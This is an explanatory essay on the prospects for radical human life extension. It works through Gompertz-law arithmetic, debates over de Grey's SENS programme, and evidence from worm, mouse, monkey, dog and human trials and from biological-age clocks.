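Simple algebra gives the size of the task. Under the Gompertz law, death rates double about every eight years of age, so they rise in proportion to exp(bx), where x is age and b is ln 2 / 8, or about 0.087. Suppose that medicine also lowers the death rate at every age by the same proportion each year, at a rate r. The death rate at age x, t years from now, is then

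a · exp(bx − rt)

where a sets the general level. A person does not stay at one age, though. Someone who is 40 today will be 40 + t in t years' time, so their own death rate will be a · exp(40b + (b − r)t). If r is smaller than b, their risk still rises with time, only more slowly. If r equals b, ageing and medical progress cancel out, and they face the same risk at 90 as at 40. If r is larger than b, they become safer every year.

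To reach the threshold, r = b, death rates must fall by about 8.3% a year at every adult age. De Grey put the figure at about 10%, which corresponds to a death rate that doubles in a little over seven years of aging. He described this decline as not unimaginably fast, since it only has to match the difference in risk between people one year apart in age.

By the same formula, falling death rates postpone each level of risk by r/b years each year, so a 2% yearly fall adds 0.02/0.087, or about 0.23 years of life expectancy per year. That is close to the rise of 0.243 years per year that Oeppen and Vaupel found in record female life expectancy since 1840, although the match is partly a coincidence, because much of the early rise came from saving children. Reaching Olshansky's threshold for radical life extension, 0.3 years per year, would take a yearly fall of about 2.6%. A yearly fall of 8.3%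 would raise life expectancy by one year per year.

Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* (2024) quotes a finding by Olshansky and colleagues that death rates from age 65 upwards fell by 30.2% between 1990 and 2019 in the longest-lived populations. This is about 1.2% a year, one-seventh of the pace needed. Olshansky's team calculated that another fall of the same size would add only 2.5 years to life expectancy at birth. The formula gives 4.1 years if death rates fall that much for all adults, and about 3 if they do so only for people over 65, so if anything it overstates the gain.

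If death rates fell 8.3% a year, they would halve every eight years and fall 32-fold in 40 years. An 80-year-old's chance of dying within the year would have to drop from about 32 in 1,000 now to 1 in 1,000. Death rates would also have to keep falling just as fast past age 95, where progress has been weakest.

A person's gain depends heavily on their age when such progress begins. The next table shows the average years left at three starting ages, assuming a risk of death of 1 in 1,000 at age 40 that doubles every eight years of age.

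| Age when progress begins | Chance of dying that year | Years left with no progress | Years left if death rates fall 2% a year | Years left if they fall 8.3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1% | 45 | 56 | 1,000 |
| 60 | 0.57% | 27 | 32 | 177 |
| 80 | 3.2% | 13 | 14 | 31 |

If death rates fell by 8.3% a year, each person's annual risk of death would stay where it was when the progress began, and their average remaining years would be one divided by that risk. People who were 40 at the start would stay at a low risk, and people who were 80 would stay at a high one. De Grey made the same point by saying that if death rates fell by 10% a year indefinitely, the first 1,000-year-old would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first 150-year-old. Those who received the treatments just in time would spend many frail years at high risk and would probably live no more than 20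 or 30 years longer than their parents, while slightly younger people would never become frail.

At 10% a year, the formula implies that 95% of 40-year-olds and 18% of 80-year-olds would never die, because a person's risk falls so quickly that the total over all future years is finite. Nobody expects this, since medicine can't push deaths from accidents and violence towards zero at the same speed. The formula is useful for finding the threshold but unrealistic beyond it.

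In de Grey's version, treatments arrive in steps. Even the first, "partial" repair must cut people's death rates by 82% to give them the risks of someone 20 years younger. That is more than the roughly 75% cut that Olshansky, Carnes and Cassel expected from curing all the major degenerative diseases.

### Why curing one disease adds so little

Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in rich countries. If it disappeared and death rates at every adult age fell by a quarter, the formula gives an average gain of ln(1/0.75)/0.087, or 3.3 years. All of that gain goes to the quarter of people who would have died of cancer. They gain only about 13 years each, because most would have been old when cancer killed them and would soon have faced a high risk of heart disease, stroke or dementia.

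Eliminating a disease that causes a tenth of deaths adds 1.2 years to life expectancy. Halving all adult death rates adds eight years, cutting them by three-quarters adds 16, and cutting them by 90% adds about 27. Each further halving adds the same eight years, however many lives it saves, because the risk of death climbs steeply with age.

This is why a cure for cancer would barely affect forecasts of how long people will live. It is also de Grey's best reason for insisting on a complete set of repairs, since a treatment that left several major causes of death in place would have a similarly small effect.

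### Averages above a thousand years

Forecasts of lifespans above 1,000 years usually come from assuming that the risk of death stops rising with age and stays at a young adult's level. Fight Aging!'s *Where Does the 5000 Year Life Span Figure Come From?* (2004) compares ageless people to radioactive atoms. If half of them die in 500 years, someone who has lived 500 years has an even chance of living another 500. The average lifespan then depends only on the yearly risk of death.

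The philosopher Nick Bostrom, formerly of Oxford, suggested in a Business Insider interview in November 2026 that AI could help extend human lives to 1,200 to 1,400 years. According to Life.ru's report on the interview, *Учёный допустил увеличение продолжительности жизни до 1400 лет благодаря ИИ* (2026), he assumed that nobody would die of ageing but that accidents and other illnesses would continue, and he called the estimate conservative.

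Bostrom gives the calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a working paper on how soon to build AI far beyond human ability. Healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries have a yearly death rate of about 0.05% to 0.08%, mostly from external causes. If that rate stayed at 0.07% for life, the average time left would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. The lower figure of 1,200 years corresponds to a rate of about 0.083%, just above his range. The full range gives averages from 1,250 to 2,000 years, so a small difference in the assumed death rate changes the average by centuries.

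Even with a constant 0.07% annual risk of death, about 7% of people would be dead within a century, and half within about 990 years. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that ageing has ended, so it is no evidence that ageing will end, or when. Bostrom uses it to work out how much risk of extinction from AI would be worth accepting for longer lives. If people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 after a successful launch of AI, launching raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that everyone dies is below 97%. If AI adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing remains untreated, that limit falls to 33%.

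### Is ageing accumulated damage?

Phoenix and de Grey's main evidence for the damage theory is that lifespan depends relatively little on environment, which suggests that age-related decline comes from inside the body. Mathematical models lend the theory some support. *Exponential increase in mortality with age is a generic property*, a 2020 study, simulated systems that accumulate damage and repair it. If the rate of repair declined steadily with age, mortality rose exponentially, matching the Gompertz law, regardless of how the damage occurred.

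*Foundations of Gerophysics*, a 2026 meeting report, describes a related model from Uri Alon's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. In this model, the body produces damage faster as it ages, while its ability to remove damage reaches a maximum. The model reproduces the exponential rise in death rates, the slowing of that rise at the oldest ages, and the increase in disease with age.

These successes are weaker evidence for de Grey's programme than they appear. If many different mixtures of damage and repair produce the Gompertz law, matching observed death rates can't show whether his seven kinds of damage are the ones that matter.

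Some biologists doubt that damage is the main cause of ageing. *A review of the biomedical innovations for healthy longevity* summarises a talk in which David Gems of University College London said that recent tests, including some in worms, had often failed to support the theory that oxidative damage causes ageing. He prefers the scientist Mikhail Blagosklonny's explanation, in which the genetic programmes that build the body and let it reproduce keep running in later life, when they are no longer useful. On this account, the resulting overactivity makes tissues grow or waste away abnormally and causes disease.

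If Gems is right, the best treatment may be to turn the programmes down, and a doctor who only cleared away the results would have to keep doing so while the programmes produced more. De Grey's approach could still work, since he proposes periodic repair anyway, but it would be harder than he supposed. Gems, Okholm and Lemoine (2024), in *Inflated expectations*, argue that the field's shift from understanding ageing to developing treatments is premature. De Grey's proposal rests on the opposite view, that doctors can repair damage without settling how it arose.

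### Can doctors repair what they do not understand?

De Grey's colleagues attacked this claim most fiercely. In 2005 the biologist Huber Warner and 27 other specialists in ageing, including Austad and Olshansky, published a criticism of SENS in *EMBO Reports*. They objected that none of the proposed repairs had lengthened the life of any organism, let alone a human, and that turning old people into young ones within a lifetime was far from plausible.

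The objection about missing results was fair in 2005, though biologists have since lengthened the lives of mice by removing senescent cells. The objection is weaker against a plan whose parts are meant to work together. Repairing one kind of damage could add little to lifespan, just as curing one disease does, because the other kinds would still kill. But this defence makes SENS hard to test. If a repair's failure to lengthen life on its own doesn't count against the programme, critics can't refute it until someone has developed nearly all the repairs.

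In 2005 the magazine *Technology Review* then offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist who could prove the SENS programme "so wrong as to be unworthy of learned debate", in the words of Fight Aging!'s *Judge the SENS Challengers For Yourself* (2006). The magazine and the Methuselah Foundation, which de Grey had created, each put up half the money, according to Live Science's *One Quest for Immortality Not Quite Science, Experts Say*. The five judges included Craig Venter, who had sequenced the human genome, Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

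Five teams entered and three met the terms. In July 2006 the judges announced that nobody had won, although they unanimously considered the entry by Preston Estep and colleagues the most eloquent, according to Bionity's *De Grey Technology Review controversy*. Venter wrote that Estep's team had not shown that SENS was unworthy of discussion, but that SENS supporters had not made a compelling case for it either. Brooks doubted that Estep's team understood engineering. *Technology Review*'s editor, Jason Pontin, still gave his half of the prize to the team, which planned to donate it to the American Federation for Aging Research, according to Fight Aging!'s *On the SENS Challenge Result* (2006).

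Both sides disliked or reinterpreted the outcome. In *Preston Estep et al. Dissent*, Estep (2006) complained that none of the judges had relevant expertise in ageing and that they knew little of the scientific debate they were assessing. De Grey concluded that his colleagues had been unwise to condemn SENS so publicly, since a panel of eminent scientists had rejected all three attempts to discredit it.

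De Grey's reading claims too much. The contest asked only whether SENS was too absurd to debate, and a proposal can pass that test even if it has very little chance of working. The judges also found that SENS could not yet be verified by experiment. In a later commentary, Warner argued that SENS was so unlikely to succeed that scientists should not pursue it. In *SENS is hard, yes, but not too hard to try*, de Grey (2006) welcomed the commentary's measured tone but said its conclusion rested on factual and logical errors. De Grey has a reasonable case for funding the research, because a small chance of preventing most deaths could justify a large budget. But a forecaster needs to know how small that chance is, and neither of them could show that.

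Philosophers have since examined the idea of repair. *The machine-like repair of aging* identifies three assumptions in SENS: that ageing can be repaired, that reversing all molecular damage would rejuvenate people, and that the human body is a sophisticated machine. The machine comparison is useful up to a point. A mechanic can keep a vintage car running for a century without understanding why it rusts, but he can switch off the engine and replace any part, whereas a doctor must work on a living patient and can't replace the brain without losing the person.

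Other critics argued from evolution. Since natural selection has never produced a mammal that repairs itself indefinitely, they saw no reason to expect engineers to succeed quickly, and they thought an intervention drastic enough to do so might cause worse problems than it solved. The usual reply draws on the classic theories of ageing, in which ageing persists because natural selection acts only weakly on genes whose effects appear late in life, when most wild animals are already dead. If so, the absence of complete repair does not show that it is impossible.

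Bega and Hadany (2026), in *Evolution of Senescence by Damage Accumulation That Accelerates With Age*, question that view. Their model of genes that affect mortality throughout life suggests that biology limits how far the risk from internal damage can fall. If they are right, the lack of self-repairing mammals is more worrying than the classic theories imply. However, their model concerns what natural selection can do with an animal's own genes, whereas a doctor can inject new cells or enzymes.

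### Can repair stay ahead of the damage it leaves?

One kind of partial repair removes a fixed share of all the damage at each treatment. Suppose the body gains one unit of damage a year and dies at 80 units, and a patient starts treatment at 60. If each treatment removes half the damage and the patient returns every ten years, the total falls from 60 units to 30, climbs to 40, falls to 20, climbs to 30, and eventually moves between about 10 and 20. After the first treatment, the patient never has more damage than an untreated 40-year-old, even if the treatment never improves.

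Suppose that the treatment completely removes half the kinds of damage but can't touch the other half. The patient leaves the first treatment with 30 units, still gains half a unit a year, and reaches 80 units at age 160. Treatments must then improve, but researchers would have a century to find a way of treating the rest. De Grey's argument is therefore robust to imperfect treatments but much more fragile if some kinds of damage can't be treated at all.

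Mutations in the DNA of ordinary cells are a likely example of damage that is hard to repair, because each cell collects different ones. *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*, a 2026 study, modelled people who age in no other way. It fixed their death rate at that of today's 30-year-olds, much as Bostrom did with 20-year-olds, but let mutations accumulate until organs failed. Median lifespan was 146 to 194 years, about twice today's 79. In this model, one unrepaired kind of damage removes most of Bostrom's 1,400 years. The model assumes that doctors neither transplant organs nor reduce mutations, and de Grey would dispute both assumptions. He proposes replacing lost cells, and he has argued that cancer is the only serious harm such mutations do within a normal lifespan.

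In reality, damage also builds up faster with age, and different kinds of damage affect one another. *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* describes the field's move from single-cause theories towards several interconnected processes. These interactions could help de Grey's argument if removing one kind of damage slows the others, or hurt it if the untreated kinds quickly restore what doctors have removed. Only experiments that combine several repairs in the same animal can show which effect is larger.

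Alon's model gives some reason for optimism. According to Fight Aging!'s *The Saturating-Removal Model of Damage Accumulation and Effects of Lifestyle on Aging*, if people differed by more than a few percent in how fast they produce or remove damage, some of them would live to unrealistic ages. This implies that people barely differ in these rates, and that a drug speeding up removal by, say, 10% could have a much larger effect than anything recorded in untreated people. That prediction assumes that the model holds far outside the conditions in which the researchers tested it.

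Testing a life-extending treatment also takes far longer than testing an aircraft wing, which designers could do in an afternoon. A 30% gain gives the first patients about 20 years, but according to Fight Aging!, a blog that supports de Grey's approach, just measuring how much a new treatment extends healthy life would take "a good 20 years or more". If researchers had to wait for each result before starting on the next treatment, the first patients would use up their extra years before the second generation of treatments arrived. Researchers could avoid this by developing several generations at once and judging them by earlier signs, such as whether treated people's organs work like those of younger people. But no one yet knows which early signs reliably predict a longer life.

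## Experiments on ageing in animals and people

Biologists have known how to lengthen a mammal's life since the 1930s, when rats on a restricted diet at Cornell University outlived well-fed ones. Such experiments can show how much a treatment changes the pace of ageing. The largest gains have come in the shortest-lived animals.

### Worms and mutant mice

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* normally lives two to three weeks. In 1988 David Friedman and Thomas Johnson reported that worms with a fault in one gene, *age-1*, lived about 40% longer on average. In 1993 Cynthia Kenyon and colleagues found that a fault in another gene, *daf-2*, more than doubled worms' lifespan. Both genes help cells respond to hormones similar to insulin. In 2008 Robert Shmookler Reis's group disabled *age-1* completely, and the worms lived about ten times as long as normal.

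These experiments convinced many biologists that a few genes can control how fast an animal ages, but they are a poor guide to how much longer people could live. A young worm that runs out of food can stop developing and survive for months in a dormant state, and the gene *daf-2* normally helps control whether this happens. The long-lived mutants seem to use part of this survival programme as adults, and people have no such programme. The body cells of an adult worm have also stopped dividing, so worms don't die of cancer.

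In mice, too, the largest gains come from faults in growth signals. In 1996 Holly Brown-Borg and colleagues reported that Ames dwarf mice, which lack growth hormone, lived longer than their normal siblings, by 49% for males and 68% for females. These mice have the mutation from conception, and no treatment for adults can copy that.

### Drugs in ordinary mice

The most reliable drug tests in mammals come from the Interventions Testing Program, which the US National Institute on Aging has run since 2004. Strong, Nelson and colleagues (2025) describe its methods in *Extension of lifespan by epicatechin, halofuginone and mitoglitazone*. Laboratories in Maine, Michigan and Texas test each compound at the same time, with the same diet and handling, and publish every result. The mice are a cross of several inbred strains, so they differ genetically. A drug is therefore less likely to succeed merely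 by correcting a weakness of one strain.

Of the 66 compounds tested so far, 17 have lengthened life in at least one sex, 11 of them in males only. Three of those 11 came from the latest round, which tested six compounds. Epicatechin, a substance found in cocoa, raised males' median lifespan by 5%, and halofuginone and mitoglitazone each raised it by 9%. In earlier rounds, five compounds shortened females' lives.

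The male-only successes may be less impressive than they look. Untreated males in that round had a median lifespan of 794 days, and untreated females 870. Halofuginone raised the male median to 864 days and mitoglitazone raised it to 863, so treated males lived about as long as untreated females. Castrating male mice before puberty also lengthens their lives by about 10%, and Strong and colleagues suggest that mitoglitazone may work partly by suppressing male hormones. If these drugs work by removing a male disadvantage, they may do little for ageing in general.

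Chance must also account for a few of the successes. Strong and colleagues did not adjust their results for the number of tests. With 66 compounds and two sexes, the usual 5% significance threshold would produce about three apparent life extensions even if no compound worked. However, the programme has retested six of its successes at other doses or ages, and five worked again. The exception was aspirin, which it retested only at higher doses.

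Rapamycin is the most consistent success. Doctors use it to prevent rejection of transplanted organs, and it blocks mTOR, a protein that promotes cell growth when food is plentiful. In 2009 David Harrison and colleagues reported that the drug extended the lives of mice even when started at 600 days of age, roughly 60 in human terms. The age by which 90% of the mice had died rose by 14% in females and 9% in males. In a later study, a dose three times higher, started at nine months, raised median lifespan by 26% in females and 23% in males.

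Adding acarbose, a diabetes drug that slows the digestion of starch, extended the lives of male mice more than rapamycin alone. *Lifespan benefits for the combination of rapamycin plus acarbose and for captopril* reports that starting both drugs at nine months of age increased median lifespan by 34% in males and 28% in females, but the females did no better than females given rapamycin alone in earlier tests. These gains are among the largest that any drugs have produced in the programme.

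Popular products have often done worse. *17‐a‐estradiol late in life extends lifespan in aging UM‐HET3 male mice* reports that nicotinamide riboside, which many companies sell as an anti-ageing supplement, had no effect on lifespan in either sex. Metformin, a common diabetes drug, did not significantly lengthen life in the programme's original analysis. *The Gehan test identifies life-extending compounds overlooked by the log-rank test* (Jiang, Gelfond and colleagues, 2024) counted it as a success using a statistical test that gives more weight to early deaths. If this is right, metformin helps mice more in middle age than in old age.

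The wider literature is less trustworthy than these tests. Peto et al. (2025) built a tool for exploring all the studies that report longer lives in rodents, described in *The rodent aging interventions database (RAID)*. Such a collection is good for finding candidate treatments, but it can't show how often they fail. Many published gains also come from experiments in which the untreated animals died young. If a drug raises median lifespan from 600 days to 780, the gain is 30%, but the treated mice still die earlier than the Interventions Testing Program's untreated mice.

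### Combining treatments in old mice

De Grey's theory predicts that repairs will do little one at a time and much more together. The LEV Foundation, a charity he leads, has begun to test this. Its *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* sets the target of adding at least 12 months to both the average and the maximum lifespan of mice, with treatment starting at 18 months of age in a strain that lives at least 30 months on average. That would double the time an average mouse has left when treatment starts.

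In the foundation's first study, 1,000 mice began treatment at about 19 months. The researchers divided each sex into ten groups, which received none, some or all of four treatments: rapamycin, a drug to kill senescent cells, a gene therapy to lengthen telomeres, and blood-forming stem cells from young donors. Some of the control mice received sham injections to separate the effect of the treatments from the stress of handling. The last mouse died in February 2025.

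Mice that received all four treatments lived longer on average than the controls, but the oldest did not reach radically greater ages. In females, rapamycin alone improved survival nearly as much as all four treatments. Females that received the other three without rapamycin survived about as well as the best groups for about a year, then died rapidly until their survival matched the controls'. In males, the full combination improved survival more than rapamycin alone for most of the study.

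This result modestly supports combining treatments, but it is awkward for de Grey because the strongest treatment was rapamycin, which alters metabolism without repairing damage. He had expected little from drugs of that kind. LEV Foundation's explanation is that the benefits of a single round of repair fade as damage returns. That would fit the females' sudden decline, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the data. The study also did not properly test all four treatments. The mice showed none of the usual side effects on blood platelets from the drug against senescent cells, which suggests that it probably broke down in the gut.

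A second study should help settle the matter. LEV Foundation plans to test 20 combinations of eight treatments in 2,000 mice, repeating some treatments and giving rapamycin to every treated group. It estimated the cost at $5 million and planned to start in the second half of 2025 if it raised the money. According to Manifund's *RMR2 searching for synergies in rejuvenation biotechnology*, a funding appeal, the study is entering its pilot phase. *In footsteps of robust mouse* (2026), a blog post, predicts that repeated doses will leave maximum lifespan about the same because the obstacle is biological. Both sides have made their predictions before seeing the results, which is rare in this field.

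### Resetting old cells in mice

One of the eight treatments is partial reprogramming. In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka turned adult mouse cells back to an embryo-like state by switching on four genes, work for which he shared a Nobel Prize in 2012. Fully reprogrammed cells lose their identity and can form tumours. In partial reprogramming, researchers switch the genes on only briefly, hoping to restore a youthful pattern of gene activity without changing the cell's type.

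Alejandro Ocampo and colleagues at the Salk Institute in California reported in 2016 that switching on all four genes for two days in every seven lengthened the lives of mice with a mutation that makes them age prematurely. Median lifespan rose by a third, from 18 weeks to 24, but these were very sick animals. In 2020 a Harvard group that included the geneticist David Sinclair left out one of the genes, which promotes cancer, and used the other three to restore some vision to old mice and to mice with glaucoma-like damage.

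The best-known result in normally ageing mice came from the company Rejuvenate Bio in 2024. Its researchers gave the three genes to mice aged 124 weeks. Treated mice lived a median of 18.5 more weeks and untreated mice 8.9, which the team described as a 109% gain in remaining lifespan. Measured from birth, the gain is about 7%. Only the second figure is comparable with most other mouse results.

### Monkeys on a restricted diet

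Since the late 1980s two American teams have fed rhesus monkeys about 30% fewer calories than usual, one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison with 76 monkeys and one at the National Institute on Aging with 121. In 2009 the Wisconsin team reported fewer deaths from age-related disease among its restricted monkeys, but in 2012 the National Institute on Aging team reported that its restricted monkeys lived no longer than the others. By 2014 the Wisconsin monkeys that ate normally were dying from all causes at about 1.8 times the rate of the restricted ones.

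The two teams compared their data in a joint paper in 2017 and found that their experiments were rather different. Sugar made up about 28% of the Wisconsin food and 4% of the food at the National Institute on Aging. The Wisconsin control monkeys could eat as much as they liked, whereas the institute gave its controls measured portions to prevent obesity. The institute's controls were therefore already on a mild version of the diet, and they were slimmer and lived longer than the Wisconsin controls. The institute also started some monkeys on the diet when they were young, and those monkeys did not benefit.

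The teams concluded that calorie restriction works in adult monkeys. The comparison also suggests that avoiding obesity brings most of the benefit and that eating even less adds little. Under the Gompertz law, a treatment that lowered people's risk of death as much as the diet did in Wisconsin would add nearly seven years of life, though slim people could expect a smaller gain.

### Why the gains shrink

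The table sets the main results side by side. The gains in time are approximate.

| Animal | Usual lifespan | Treatment | Gain | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2–3 weeks | *age-1* gene disabled | about 900% | about 5 months |
| Mouse | about 2.5 years | No growth hormone from birth | 49–68% | 12–15 months |
| Mouse | about 2.5 years | Rapamycin and acarbose | 28–34% | 8–9 months |
| Monkey | about 26 years | Restricted diet, Wisconsin | roughly 10% | 2–3 years |
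| Monkey | about 26 years | Restricted diet, National Institute on Aging | none | none |

Restricted diets extend life by a much smaller percentage in animals with longer natural lifespans, but the amount of extra time does not fall as steeply. This roughly fits de Grey's argument that evolution gave species similar abilities to wait out a famine, and it implies that such a diet, or a drug that imitates its effects, would give people a few extra years at most.

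A plausible biological reason for the pattern is that humans already live much longer than other mammals of their size, so evolution may long ago have switched on the maintenance that these treatments activate in a worm or mouse. A natural experiment in Ecuador is consistent with this. Jaime Guevara-Aguirre, Valter Longo and colleagues spent 22 years following 99 people whose cells cannot respond to growth hormone, the nearest human equivalent of the dwarf mice. The group had no diabetes and almost no cancer, but they did not live unusually long. Many died in accidents or from alcohol and other causes unrelated to ageing, so the study could have missed a modest effect on ageing.

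Experiments on laboratory animals may also overstate the gains. Breeders have selected mice for fast growth and large litters, and laboratories feed them without limit. Most die of cancer, which rapamycin slows, so part of the drug's effect could be cancer treatment. When Austad and colleagues restricted the diet of mice descended from recently caught wild ones, average lifespan did not rise. In another group's study of 41 strains, a 40% restriction shortened life in more strains than it lengthened, although there were few mice of each strain. If the choice of animals inflated the results, some of the gains were not effects on ageing, and people should expect smaller ones.

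It is too early to call the pattern a law, because the monkey figures come from two colonies and one treatment, and nobody can repeat the experiment in less than about 30 years. Almost everything in the table also works by altering growth or metabolism. The shrinkage is good evidence that treatments of this type will add years, not decades, to human lives. It is much weaker evidence about repeated repair or reprogramming, which researchers have not tested for effects on lifespan in any long-lived animal.

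### Dogs

Pet dogs live in their owners' homes and get many of the same diseases, and they age fast enough for a trial to measure survival within a few years. The American company Loyal is testing LOY-002, a daily pill that acts on metabolism, in older dogs. Loyal (2026) reports that its trial, STAY, has enrolled 1,300 dogs at 70 clinics. The company gave the first dose in December 2023 and expects the trial to take about four years, so it should learn around the end of 2027 whether treated dogs live longer.

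LOY-002 could reach the market before then. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can conditionally approve an animal drug that has a reasonable expectation of effectiveness, which lets the company sell it while gathering proof. Conditional approval would not show that the pill extends life. The agency accepted Loyal's case on effectiveness in February 2025 and its safety data, which included data from more than 400 treated dogs in STAY, in January 2026. Early in 2025 Loyal expected to complete the remaining requirements by the end of that year, but in January 2026 it expected to finish the last one and apply "next year". A second Loyal drug, LOY-003 for large breeds, was still in early development in November 2026, according to *Argenta und Loyal geben Partnerschaft zur Weiterentwicklung von LOY-003 bekannt* (2026).

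The Dog Aging Project, a large academic study of pets in the United States, is testing rapamycin in a trial called TRIAD. Its researchers are measuring lifespan, heart function, cognition and other aspects of health. By the time of a 2025 paper, they had screened 252 dogs and enrolled 158, according to *Why canine healthspan matters more than lifespan* (Nagy, 2026). They originally planned for 580 dogs, and with far fewer they could miss a real but modest gain.

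### Why trials in people rarely count deaths

A trial that started with 40-year-olds and waited for half of them to die would last more than 40 years. Starting with older people helps only partly. Suppose 3,000 people aged 70 take either a drug or a placebo for six years, and the drug lowers the death rate by 15%. Under the Gompertz law, with typical rich-country death rates, about 151 of the 1,500 people on the placebo would die, and about 129 of those on the drug. If the drug had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance in about one trial in six.

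Researchers therefore combine several outcomes. If the combined outcome (a first heart attack, stroke, cancer or dementia diagnosis, or death) is four times as common as death alone, the expected counts in the same trial's two groups are about 518 and 454. Chance would produce a gap that large in only about one trial in 80. TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin), a trial that Nir Barzilai of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York proposed in the mid-2010s, would use a combined outcome of this kind. Its design calls for following about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for around six years.

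TAME's organisers struggled for years to raise money, partly because metformin is a cheap generic drug and no company would profit from it. The case for metformin has also weakened. A British study in 2014 found that diabetics taking it outlived similar people without diabetes, but Danish researchers found no such advantage in 2022. With a combined outcome, a drug could succeed by delaying one common disease without affecting the rest of ageing. TAME would still give regulators a way to judge drugs aimed at ageing, which is much of its purpose.

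Companies run trials large enough to compare death rates when expected sales of a drug can cover the cost. In the SELECT trial, Novo Nordisk gave its obesity drug semaglutide or a placebo to 17,604 overweight people with heart disease for a little over three years. Deaths from any cause were 19% lower in the semaglutide group. If that effect lasted for life, it would add about 2.4 years to life expectancy under the Gompertz law. No drug that companies or researchers have promoted as a treatment for ageing has comparable evidence in people.

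### Rapamycin and senescent cells in people

Joan Mannick and colleagues, then at Novartis, gave 218 people over 65 either a placebo or everolimus, a close relative of rapamycin, for six weeks. They reported in 2014 that everolimus improved the response to a flu vaccine by about 20%, which suggested a younger immune system. The company resTORbio then tested a related drug in about 1,000 older people, but it did not reduce respiratory illnesses, and the company stopped the programme in 2019.

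The PEARL trial, published in 2025, is the longest placebo-controlled test of rapamycin in healthy people so far. A little over 100 people took 5 mg, 10 mg or a placebo once a week for 48 weeks. Fat around the internal organs, the main measure, did not change. Women on 10 mg gained lean tissue and reported less pain, and people on 5 mg reported better general health, but these were a few positive results among many measures. Side effects were similar in all groups. The trial used specially prepared capsules that the body absorbs poorly, so the effective doses were lower than stated. The trial shows that a low weekly dose is tolerable for about a year, but it provides almost no evidence about lifespan.

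Drugs that kill senescent cells have produced mixed results. In mice, a combination of dasatinib (a leukaemia drug) and quercetin (a plant compound) raised remaining lifespan by 36% when treatment began in old age. In people, Unity Biotechnology's injection for arthritic knees relieved pain no better than a placebo in a trial reported in 2020. In a trial of 60 older women published in 2024, dasatinib and quercetin did not reduce bone breakdown, the trial's main measure.

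The best human result so far came in October 2026, when Koning and colleagues reported in *Nature Metabolism* on 31 people with scarring from fatty liver disease. According to the Dutch trial register Onderzoek met Mensen, patients took dasatinib and quercetin, or a placebo, three days a week for three weeks, then stopped for four weeks, and repeated this cycle three times. Biopsies showed that scarring improved in eight of the 17 people on the drugs (47%) and one of the 14 on the placebo (7%). Side effects were about twice as common on the drugs, but all of them passed. This is evidence that the drugs can help a diseased liver, but a few different biopsy results would erase the difference.

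### The first reprogrammed human cells

*World-first* (Ledford, 2026) reported that in June 2026 a patient became the first person to receive partial reprogramming. The treatment, ER-100, comes from Life Biosciences, a Boston company that Sinclair co-founded, and builds on the Harvard mouse work. It is meant to treat glaucoma and another disease of the optic nerve, in which the nerve suddenly loses its blood supply. The trial mainly measures safety and tolerability, with vision as an additional measure (Life Biosciences, 2026).

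Doctors inject a harmless virus carrying the three reprogramming genes into one eye. The genes switch on only while the patient takes doxycycline, a common antibiotic, so doctors can switch them off by stopping the pills. The first three patients, all with glaucoma, received the lowest dose and were due to take doxycycline for eight weeks, according to DeepTech's *返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026). The trial will enrol up to 18 people, and Veeva's *Evaluating ER-100 for safety in people with glaucoma*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists follow-up of up to five years.

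In October the company presented its first results to American eye doctors. Park (2026), in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, reported that the treatment appeared safe and that two of the three patients showed early signs of better vision. The improvement was in visual field tests, in which patients press a button when they see a faint light. People often score better on these tests with practice, and the trial has no untreated group. According to DeepTech, it is still unclear whether the gains will last after patients stop taking doxycycline or extend to reading an eye chart.

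The safety result matters more at this stage because tumours are the main fear with reprogramming, although eight weeks is too short to rule them out. The eye is the easiest place to start because it is small, enclosed and easy to examine. Another company, NewLimit, plans to try reprogramming in the liver. Treating a whole person would mean delivering the genes safely to most organs, which nobody has yet done. LEV Foundation points out that reprogramming would also leave some damage in place, including the stiffening of the material between cells.

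### Biological-age clocks

Biological-age clocks are meant to measure ageing directly, so that researchers don't have to wait for deaths or diseases. The geneticist Steve Horvath built the best-known early one in 2013. It estimates a person's age, typically to within about four years, from chemical tags at 353 places in their DNA that change with age. Later clocks predict the risk of death or the current pace of ageing, and some use proteins in the blood.

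Clock readings help predict survival. In 2015 Riccardo Marioni and colleagues found that people whose DNA clock read five years older than their real age had a 21% higher risk of death. Under the Gompertz law, actually being five years older raises the risk by 54%, so an extra year on the clock raised it less than half as much as an extra year of real age. Mouse clocks also run slower in animals that live longer because of dwarfism or a restricted diet. This is the best evidence for the clocks, since it connects a treatment, a clock reading and a longer life in the same kind of animal.

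Evidence from the CALERIE trial is less encouraging. About 200 people either cut their calories by an average of 12% for two years or ate normally. When researchers later applied three ageing clocks to the participants' stored blood, one showed ageing slowing by 2% to 3%, and the other two showed no effect. A trial using only one of these clocks could therefore have reported either a success or a failure. Some early clocks also had large measurement errors, giving readings up to nine years apart when laboratories tested the same blood sample twice.

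Illness also makes an ageing clock's reading hard to interpret. Insilico Medicine used AI to help design rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (Garth, 2026) reports that six protein clocks gave younger readings for patients who took the drug in a trial. Garth notes that slower ageing is hard to separate from the effect of treating the disease. Sick lungs change the proteins in the blood, so any effective lung drug might make a patient's blood look younger.

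Even a clock that predicts death well may mislead when a drug changes its reading. Irregular heartbeats predict death after a heart attack, but in a trial around 1990, drugs that suppressed them more than doubled the number of deaths, with 63 among 755 patients against 26 among 743 on a placebo. A clock could fail in the same way if a drug altered the tags on DNA without altering whatever makes old people ill.

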